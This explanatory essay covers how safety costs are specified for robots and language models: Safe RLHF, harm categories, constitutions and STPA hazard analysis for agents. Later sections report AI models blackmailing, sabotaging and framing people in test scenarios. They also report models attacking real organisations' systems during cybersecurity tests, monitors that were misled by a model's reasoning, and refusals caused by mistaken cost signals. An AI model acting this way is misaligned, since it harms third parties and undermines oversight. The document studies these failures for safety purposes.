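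Later work relaxed some of these demands. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still requires the written reward to be a weighted sum of features, but the true reward can take any form for which the probabilities can be approximated. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these rewards as separate evidence. This reduced the designers' work and improved performance. A warehouse team could write one cost for narrow aisles and another for the loading dock, then add a third when the building changes.

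### Who may change a constraint?

Software could revise a constraint within hours, by inferring it again from recent demonstrations or by resetting a threshold from recent data. The danger is that violations which people have tolerated become the new rule. Suppose a program resets the minimum gap between robots and people every month to the gap that robots kept on 95 per cent of passes, and the result is 5 per cent shorter each time. After a year, a gap of 1.4 metres has shrunk to

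$$1.4 \times 0.95^{12} \approx 0.76 \text{ metres},$$

although nobody ever approved that distance.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this kind of gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift". In their example, an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a neural network, and a safeguard switches the network off when its position estimates go wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests. The operator then lets it act later, to get aircraft off the runway faster, and it works in 6 of 10 cases. Combining the two sets of results lowers the safeguard's estimated success rate only from 75 to 71 per cent (30 of 42). Together with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, this raises the chance of an aircraft running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category.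 Relaxing the emergency braking as well raises it to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. Even then, there is a 79 per cent chance that 1,000 operations will pass without an aircraft leaving the runway.

Denney and Pai insist that when an operator relaxes a safeguard, failures must still be counted by the original standard. Leveson recounts that the opposite happened at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before the toxic gas release of 1984. The refrigeration that kept the chemical cool was switched off, and the alarm's temperature threshold was raised to match. An audit two years before the release had found many of the dangerous practices, but the company did not make sure they were corrected. To prevent drift, the people who approve a change therefore also need a fixed standard to compare it with and the authority to stop operations.

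Waymo's filings suggest that human approval doesn't have to take long. In May 2024 one of its cars hit a utility pole during a low-speed manoeuvre. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a crash could happen if, among other conditions, the software gave a pole a low "damage score", which is much like setting a cost too low. A safety committee began overseeing the analysis the next day, and the first cars received new software a week after that. In the school bus case, the committee decided to release a fix 38 days after the first known incident, and the first cars received it six days later. Most of the delay came before the decision, while engineers were finding the cause and writing the fix. These are one company's accounts of two cases, but they suggest that better leading indicators would save more time than removing the committee.

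Software can still act before people do if they have analysed the response in advance. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from lowering speeds and closing areas to grounding a whole fleet. A warehouse program could impose a 1.2 m/s limit at shelf ends as soon as intrusions there exceed their threshold. On its own, it should not loosen any limit or add a tighter distance cost, which might block the aisles. Those changes need approval from a named person who does not profit from faster deliveries, and a hazard log entry giving the reason.

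## How are safety costs specified for language models?

The warehouse robot's cost depends on distances and speeds, which its equipment can measure. No instrument measures how dangerous a language model's text is, so developers use a second model to score each response. They either train that model on people's judgements or give it written rules to apply.

### When the action is a text

In a CMDP for a language model, the state is the user's prompt $x$, along with any earlier conversation, and the action is the response $y$. The model generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the usual methods score only the finished response. The sum over time in the robot's problem therefore reduces to one reward and one cost.

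Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, was already a common way to train language models when safety researchers took it up. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. With only one comparison per pair, people have to weigh usefulness against danger in their heads. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harmfulness, and set out to solve

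$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt and response.}$$

Training cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] \le d .$$

A multiplier enforces this limit in much the same way as it does for the robot.

### Fitting a cost to people's labels

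Annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If somebody asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal ranks low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness. Asking about the two separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when a single ranking covered both.

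The cost model learns from both the labels and the rankings by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w,x)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y_l$ is the less harmful one. The label $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above the cost of the less harmful one. The second term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below zero.

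Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of labelling and training, the rate fell to 2.45 per cent according to the annotators, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. They compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. As judged by GPT-4, weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier.

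The drop in harmful answers is far too large to be due to chance. But the test used the same 14 categories as the cost, so it shows that the model learned to avoid what the annotators had labelled. The sepsis agents similarly learned to avoid the decisions their designers had penalised.

The budget also has a peculiar weakness. The robot's cost never falls below zero, but a text's cost can, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Suppose that safe answers score −5 and harmful ones 5. If a fifth of the answers are harmful, the average is

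$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3,$$

which meets the limit. If training then lowers the score of the safe answers to −10, the same limit allows 47 per cent of the answers to be harmful. The trained model did much better than that, but the limit did not require it to. A developer who wants the budget to represent a rate of harm should count harmful responses, as the robot's monitor counts intrusions.

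### Where the categories came from

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, introduced the 14 categories, which range from violence, privacy violations and self-harm to "Controversial Topics, Politics". They based the definitions largely on earlier research into harmful text from language models, and they drew their questions mainly from a collection of earlier attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. The list therefore covers harms that researchers had already looked for. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some kinds of harm, that some categories overlap, and that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

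Ji and colleagues also tested a cost built directly from the harm categories. Fourteen classifiers each estimated the probability of one type of harm, and the cost was the average of their outputs. GPT-4 judged the resulting model more harmless than Alpaca-7B in 59 per cent of comparisons, compared with 83 per cent for the cost based on rankings. Using the highest of the 14 outputs instead of the average gave 64.5 per cent. Averaging dilutes serious harm. A response that certainly incites violence but fits no other category gets a cost of only 1/14, or 0.07. They also point out that a response flagged in several categories is not necessarily worse than one flagged in just one.

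### What later methods changed

Most of the later methods change how training enforces the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which is simpler. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

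Common complaints about the original method are that it is resource-intensive and unstable. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that it requires three trained models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

Researchers have changed the algorithms more than the definition of harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tests a new algorithm on a language model but still gets its harm signal from a cost model that the Safe RLHF team released. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses an earlier version of that cost model for both training and evaluation. If the cost model wrongly scores some harmful answers as safe, training can produce more of them and the evaluation will not show it.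 A high-confidence guarantee has the same limitation because it applies to the cost model's scores, not to the harm itself.

### Rules written in words

The other common source of a cost is a document describing how the model should behave, which companies call a constitution, a model specification or a code of conduct. A second language model reads the rules and a response and scores how well the response follows them. A graded rubric breaks the rules into questions with points for each. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that it used rule-based reward models for GPT-4. Developers can revise a written rule without collecting new labels, and outsiders can criticize it more easily than they can criticize a neural network.

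Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code requires models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Microsoft spent five to six months on the draft, consulted experts and invited public feedback for six weeks. It left some questions open, including how a model should deal with someone in a sensitive state. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) adds that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027.

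Expert advice and public comment help settle which values the rules should reflect, but they are not a systematic search for hazards. Microsoft has methods that are closer to one. In a report submitted under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it lists threat modelling, impact assessments, incident response and red teaming (simulated attacks by its own staff) among its ways of finding AI risks. Readers cannot tell from this list which finding led to which rule, as they could from the links in an STPA table.

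Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes much of how the company turns that document into training data. Claude writes a difficult scenario based on one section of the constitution, drafts a response, and then rewrites the response to fit the section better. The paper takes the constitution's content as given, but it does explain that Anthropic changed its safety training because an assessment of the Claude 4 models during their training found several problems, including a willingness to blackmail people in fictional scenarios. Some of the company's choices about what to train therefore came from observed failures, as the blind-corner rule in the warehouse did.

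Turning a written rule into a score takes more decisions. Microsoft's rule that any violation is a failure looks like a budget of zero, but its effect depends on how training scores an honest failure. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, and both an abandoned task and a detected violation earn 0. If the grader detects a violation with probability $q$, a model that breaks a rule to finish the task earns $1-q$ on average, while one that gives up earns nothing. Unless the grader catches every violation, breaking the rule pays. With a penalty $w$ for each detected violation, giving up pays better only when

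$$w > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The penalty must exceed 0.25 points if the grader catches 80 per cent of violations, and 4 points if it catches 20 per cent.

### One question from two people

A harm category describes the content of a text, while a hazard is a state of the world that can lead to a loss. Whether a text creates a hazard therefore depends on who receives it and what they might do with it.

Take the question "How many paracetamol tablets can I take in a day?" The packet gives the answer. Nothing in the answer is hateful or criminal, though a nervous annotator might file it under self-harm. For an STPA, the loss is serious injury or death, and the hazard is that the user is about to take a harmful dose. Giving the limit is the command to analyse:

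| Situation | The assistant gives the limit | The assistant withholds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user has a cold and has already taken a remedy that contains paracetamol | The user can stop in time | The user may take too much by accident |
| The user wrote earlier in the conversation that they want to die | The answer may help the user to plan an overdose | A bare refusal gives the user no help |

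A list of harm categories has no equivalent of the last column. A refusal contains no dangerous content, so annotators will usually label it safe. In STPA, the analyst examines the commands a controller does not give as well as those it does, and so has to consider who might come to harm because of a refusal. In the second row, neither giving the limit nor a bare refusal is good enough. The assistant would be required to respond to what the user said earlier and direct them to help.

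A cost function can distinguish the two users only if $x$ includes the earlier messages. Dai and colleagues worked with single exchanges, so their cost model would assign an answer the same cost for both users. The robot's cost function had a similar gap when the state did not include the height of the load. Including the whole conversation in $x$ helps, but many people at risk will not mention the risk, and a language model has no sensor that could detect it.

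Categories are still useful because annotators can apply them quickly, and because some content, such as instructions for abusing a child, is dangerous in almost any context. They work worst for ordinary information that is dangerous only to a few people.

### Errors in both directions

A cost model can miss a harmful answer or penalise a harmless one. The first cost model that Dai and colleagues trained classified 95.6 per cent of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was about 85 per cent in the later rounds, which added prompts from red teaming. A model trained on data from all three rounds reached 85.8 per cent. Human annotators also gave the same safety label only 82 per cent of the time in the larger BeaverTails dataset.

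Because most requests are harmless, a cost model with these error rates can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and that the cost model misclassifies 14.2 per cent of both harmful and harmless answers. It then catches 86 harmful answers but also flags about 1,400 harmless ones, which make up 94 per cent of all the answers it flags. The error rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the test responses mostly answered provocative questions. But even if the model flagged only 2 per cent of harmless answers, false alarms would outnumber the harmful answers by about two to one. The language model can avoid these mistaken costs by refusing, since a refusal is unlikely to incur a cost.

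The reward for helpfulness discourages refusals. Dai and colleagues' final model received higher helpfulness ratings than the original, so it cannot have refused everything. Ji and colleagues found that a model trained on an older dataset and a fixed combination of scores often declined to answer or gave too little detail. GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful than Alpaca-7B's in 65 per cent of comparisons, compared with 86 per cent for the model trained with a separate cost.

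Such comparisons do not separate out refusals of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and neither paper gives a rate for these. A developer can measure the rate with a separate set of harmless requests, such as the question about tablets from somebody with a cold, and can give wrongful refusals their own cost and budget. If the model refuses none of about 300 such requests, then by the rule of thumb for clean runs the rate is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That result would apply only to requests like those in the set.

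### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues show how a narrow fix can mislead its developers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of fictional scenario, in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. It took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Selecting the responses with Anthropic's learned preference model for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think this model was poorly calibrated for such situations, a recent example of a learned score failing on cases unlike its training data.

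Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3 per cent, or about 1 per cent with a larger set. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

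The researchers got better results with a different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. This dataset matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's audit. The explanations were crucial, as the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit the constitution.

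A cost for blackmail alone could easily fail in the same way as the first dataset. Blackmail, sabotage and false accusations are three routes to a broader hazard, which is that the model harms people to achieve its goal. Penalising one route is like fixing the leaking valve in the chemical plant without asking how else the chemicals could escape. After such training, a score of zero on blackmail is also little evidence that the model avoids the other routes. A developer can guard against this by training on some routes to a hazard and keeping others for the audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider narrow training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular trick.

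The benefit of explanations suggests another use for hazard analysis. A hazard log records why each rule exists, so a developer could train a model on those reasons as well as on the penalties. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) provides some support for this by showing that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different specifications. Neither study tested reasons taken from a hazard log.

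The evidence is limited to Anthropic's own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and Kutasov and colleagues work at the company. Most experiments trained the model to imitate good responses without penalizing bad ones, although the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same scenarios. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Preventing that still requires a score that does not reward it.

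## Can hazard analysis cover open-ended tasks?

A hazard analysis needs a boundary around the system, a list of the commands its controllers can give, and an operating domain (the conditions in which the system will work). The warehouse robot has all three. Its policy gives two commands, speed and steering. Suppose five contexts matter: an empty aisle, a person ahead, a blind corner, a tall load and a wet floor. STPA's four questions then give 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 entries, which a team can fill in during an afternoon.

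An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a program that runs code. With 50 tools and 20 contexts, the table has

$$50 \times 4 \times 20 = 4{,}000 \text{ entries}.$$

At five minutes per entry, one analyst would need eight weeks to cover single calls alone. Sequences of calls can add hazards. Reading a private file and posting on a public page may each be harmless, but reading the file and then posting can leak it. Fifty tools make 2,500 ordered pairs, which would need 200,000 entries and take the analyst about eight years.

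These counts are too high in one respect, because most contexts make no difference to most commands. Thomas's train door controller had 324 combinations of conditions but needed only five rows. But Thomas knew which five variables described the door's situation. Nobody can list those variables for a general assistant, whose users bring it new situations every day. The number of tools is also misleading, since a tool that runs code takes up one row of the table but can do almost anything a computer can.

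Researchers have tried to work around this by narrowing the agent's task, by analysing the organisation around the agent instead of the agent's individual actions, and by having language models fill in the table.

### A calendar agent with three tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works as designed.

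The analysis starts from the people whom the agent affects, including those who never use it, such as the other people at the meeting. For each of them, the analysts ask what that person values and invert the answer to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. The analysts then look for behaviour that could lead to each loss and write requirements for the losses that matter enough:

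- REQ1: emails about an event contain only its essential details (time, location, title and description), and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- REQ2: whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else who is attending.

A language model can try to follow these sentences, but a program cannot check them. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two specifications:

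- SPEC1: the details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it, and information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that its recipient should not see. The user can confirm how private something is.
- SPEC2: one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

SPEC1 is a rule about information flow, which tracks data from the tool that supplies it to the tool that sends it out. SPEC2 is a rule about the order of actions, like the warehouse robot's formula for late braking. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four tiers of enforcement:

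| Tier | What the program does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Putting private data into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Emailing each attendee once after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | Sending the first notice to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The design reserves confirmation for ambiguous or serious cases, because people who see too many requests start to approve them out of habit.

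To apply these tiers, the program needs information on which data are private. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which provides only minimal, optional labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool have labels for what it can do (read, write or execute), how confidential its data are and how far its output can be trusted.

They checked the design with Alloy, a language for modelling systems whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none once the rules were added, and useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants.

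Such a search covers far more cases than a set of test runs, but this one examined a model of the tools, not a working agent, and did not include longer sequences. It also relied on correct labels. If the calendar service mislabels the title of the medical appointment as public, the email passes every check. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts calls.

The rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper forbids emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and SPEC2 requires emails after every change. Under both rules, the agent could not move any meeting, much as some of the limits on the cooling plants left the agent there with no permitted action. SPEC1 is also very strict about derived information. The meeting's new time depends on when the private appointment is, so on a literal reading the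 agent needs the user's confirmation before telling anybody the new time. The paper also suggests hiding unrelated events from the agent while it writes the email, which would remove much of the problem.

Doshi and colleagues propose using the specifications as runtime limits, but the specifications could also supply training costs. In a simulated calendar, a monitor could add 1 to the cost for each email that contains private data and for each missing notice. An agent that had learned to leave out the appointment would rarely be blocked at runtime.

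The paper covers only agents with a specific task. It argues that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent because its scope is so wide. The calendar agent, by contrast, needs only 3 × 4 = 12 entries per context, and it is fairly clear who could be harmed.

### Analysing the organisation around the agent

An analyst can apply hazard analysis to a general agent by treating the company that uses it as the system to analyze. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, does this for a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent in its own research. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops and forecasting, but Mylius did not find a structured hazard-identification method in them.

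STPA identified technical, human and organisational causes that an unstructured analysis might miss, and every cause could be traced back to a hazard and a loss. The comparison with the earlier safety argument for this scenario was not a strict test, because that argument did not aim to be exhaustive. Mylius took the hazards from an assumed threat model, so the study shows more about STPA's ability to find causes than to find hazards. Mylius analysed only one of 18 hazards in detail.

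Mylius cites a pilot at Google on the reliability of online services as evidence that the work is manageable. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Analysts can also reuse parts of such an analysis for similar systems, which reduces the work needed for each one.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analysed a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents, using STPA and two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks an early description of a system for missing responsibilities and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ways that ordinary variations in several people's work can combine to cause harm. Only the resonance method needed adapting, because it assumes that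 technology behaves consistently, and AI agents do not. The three methods found weaknesses in how the organisation worked that testing the model alone would have missed.

Carlucci and colleagues kept the analysis manageable by treating the whole coding agent as one of three controllers. They call the results exploratory rather than exhaustive and expect other analysts would find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards because too little public data exists on how often things go wrong.

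An analysis at this level mostly produces requirements for the company. One such requirement is that safeguards must match the capabilities of the model in use. This can determine whether the company deploys a model and what permissions the model gets. But it cannot serve as a training cost, because no monitor could determine from a single agent action whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

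### Language models as analysts

Language models can cheaply fill in thousands of similar entries, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they worked through STPA's checklist of unsafe control actions effectively. Early attempts at whole analyses went less well. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides from MIT, ChatGPT was asked for a satellite's hazards and could not produce one that met the STPA Handbook's definition. It offered component failures instead, such as a processing unit not carrying out its commands. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not build on their own earlier answers when they worked alone. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, also judged ChatGPT too unreliable without human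 help, but thought that a carefully designed process using it might outperform human experts.

The share of usable entries varies widely between studies. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful. The test used an aircraft braking example from the STPA Handbook, so the model may have seen the published answers in training. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid.

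These percentages do not count the hazards a model leaves out. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of the field, lists missed rare hazards among the recurring problems, along with generic or duplicate entries and unstated assumptions. Asking the model again can add missing entries, but it also adds wrong ones. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), precision, the share of entries that were correct, fell steadily as the researchers added queries. They used further queries to filter out the errors.

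#### Comparison with engineers' analyses

The largest comparison with human experts comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern one fault, a car producing unintended drive force. The models had to describe the hazardous event, name the people at risk and rate the danger.

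Another language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 1, and its scores correlated strongly with engineers' ratings. Most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing the hazardous event, including its causes and circumstances. By this measure, the models' accounts of the event rarely matched the engineers', though Wu and colleagues call them plausible. The models often left out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The engineers' descriptions, which served as the reference answers, may explain part of the low score. One of them mentions a downhill road that is not in the scenario as printed.

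The models did badly at rating danger. Engineers rate how often a situation arises, how severe the injuries would be and how easily the driver could avoid them, and a standard table converts the three ratings into a grade. Wu and colleagues scored the models' grades with a measure that weights rare and common grades equally and gives 1 for a perfect result. The best model reached 0.261. A few hand-written rules reached 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

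Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. Of the cases that the engineers had graded as needing special safety requirements, the models graded 41.0 per cent as needing none, up from 14.9 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a designer should not set a budget from ratings like these. The models are more useful for suggesting hazards for a person to check.

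#### Applying STPA to the tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes it harder for the model to skip entries. For every command listed for each controller, a program creates a slot for each of STPA's four types of unsafe action. The model must either fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also writes the list of controllers, and if it omits one, the analysis has no entries for that controller.

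Tetteh and colleagues used five models to list unsafe control actions for a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number per system ranged from 45 with one model to 183 with another. Repeat runs of the same model varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 12 per cent of the average in 11 of 12 cases, so the choice of model mattered far more than chance. It is unclear whether the longer lists were better, because no safety engineers had assessed them.

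The team then had the tool apply STPA to itself. The hazards included an unlogged model call, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that distorts the analysis. The team derived eight rules for running the tool from hazards like these. When two strong models repeated the self-analysis, a keyword search found all eight rules in the result, compared with three for a weaker pair.

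That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt already contained the rules. Over three runs, the weaker pair covered 4.7 rules on average when the prompt contained none of them and 3.0 when it contained all of them. Even so, the exercise is worth copying. A team that uses a language model to write its hazard table should record which model wrote each entry and treat the system description as something an attacker could alter.

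#### Who should go first?

A model's draft may also affect what human analysts find. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from a draft tend to check what is there instead of looking for what is missing, and feel less sure of hazards that the model did not list. Siddique estimates that they spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking. Siddique bases this argument on research into how people work with automation, but did not test it on safety engineers.

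The proposed remedy is cheap. The engineers and the model work separately and then merge their lists, or the engineers finish first and ask the model for gaps. If the engineers find 60 per cent of the hazards and the model independently finds 40 per cent, the merged list contains

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 76 \text{ per cent}$$

of them. If the model finds only hazards that the engineers also found, the merged list is no better than theirs. The model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the engineers, even if its own list is mediocre.

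### A false statement about the surroundings

A complete table can still give the wrong answer if its context is false. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did. In its first account, in July, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

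Only a sentence in a prompt defined the operating domain of these tests. In an STPA table, attacking a machine is safe if the machine belongs to the exercise and hazardous if it belongs to somebody else. Analysts who asked how the hazardous case could arise might have required somebody to test the network's isolation before each exercise. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

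The false statement was only part of the cause. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September found that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. The company had at first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

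Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An analyst would therefore need separate entries for "the system is real" and "the owner has not agreed". A training cost written as if every target were simulated would be zero in both cases.

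A monitor can also repeat a model's mistake about its environment. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to misclassify the environment as simulated. A cost based on their verdicts would also have been zero. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

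Anthropic had not anticipated any of this in its pre-release tests, which never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. Applying the guideword "incorrect" to the statement "you have no internet access" would suggest such a test, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Anthropic has since added one.

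### Deployments, permissions or general values

Analysing each deployment gives the most precise requirements. A company that trains an agent for one job can use these requirements both as cost functions in training and as runtime limits. A company that rents a general model usually cannot retrain it, so it can use the requirements only as runtime limits. The analysis also needs constant maintenance. Adding a 51st tool to the agent described at the start of this section creates 80 new entries for single calls and 101 new ordered pairs. The table also does not cover new kinds of jobs that users give the agent until someone analyses them.

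Analysing broad losses and permissions takes much less work. Suppose the 50 tools fall into five groups: those that read private data, send data outside the organisation, delete records, spend money, or run code. The table then has 5 × 4 × 20 = 400 entries, and there are 25 ordered pairs of groups instead of 2,500 ordered pairs of tools. An analyst can consider "reads private data, then sends data outside" once for all the tools in those two groups. The labels that Doshi and colleagues propose would let a program enforce the resulting rule in any task. The same rule can supply a cost in many simulated tasks.

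Permissions do not prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an assistant that is allowed to email customers can send them dangerous advice. A person with a cold and a suicidal person can ask the same question about paracetamol, and any permission to answer it would apply to both. In Anthropic's tests, the assigned task was to attack a machine. A ban on attacks would have made the tests impossible, so the limit had to depend on whose machine it was.

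General values, such as those in a constitution, apply even to situations that nobody listed. A second model can turn them into a score for training and check actions at runtime, though Doshi and colleagues point out that runtime checks make harm less likely without ruling it out. But without a list of hazards, it is hard to tell which dangers the training has covered.

The evidence on general values is mixed. Tetteh and colleagues gave their tool 20 requests designed to provoke bad safety analysis, such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no principles in the prompt, 1.05 with general principles about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 principles written for hazard analysis. But this tested instructions in a prompt, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tested training and found that training on ethical reasoning carried over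 to unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's later models also behaved better in a simulated version of the tests, taking a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments, including its alignment training, may explain the improvement. A rate of 30 per cent is still far too high for an agent whose only safeguard is its values.

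Permission limits should come first for an agent that can delete records, spend money or access other people's systems, because they can hold even when the model misreads its situation. Analysing an individual deployment is worth the extra work when a permitted action could still cause serious harm, as with an assistant that gives medical advice. The model's values are the main protection for requests that neither analysis anticipated.
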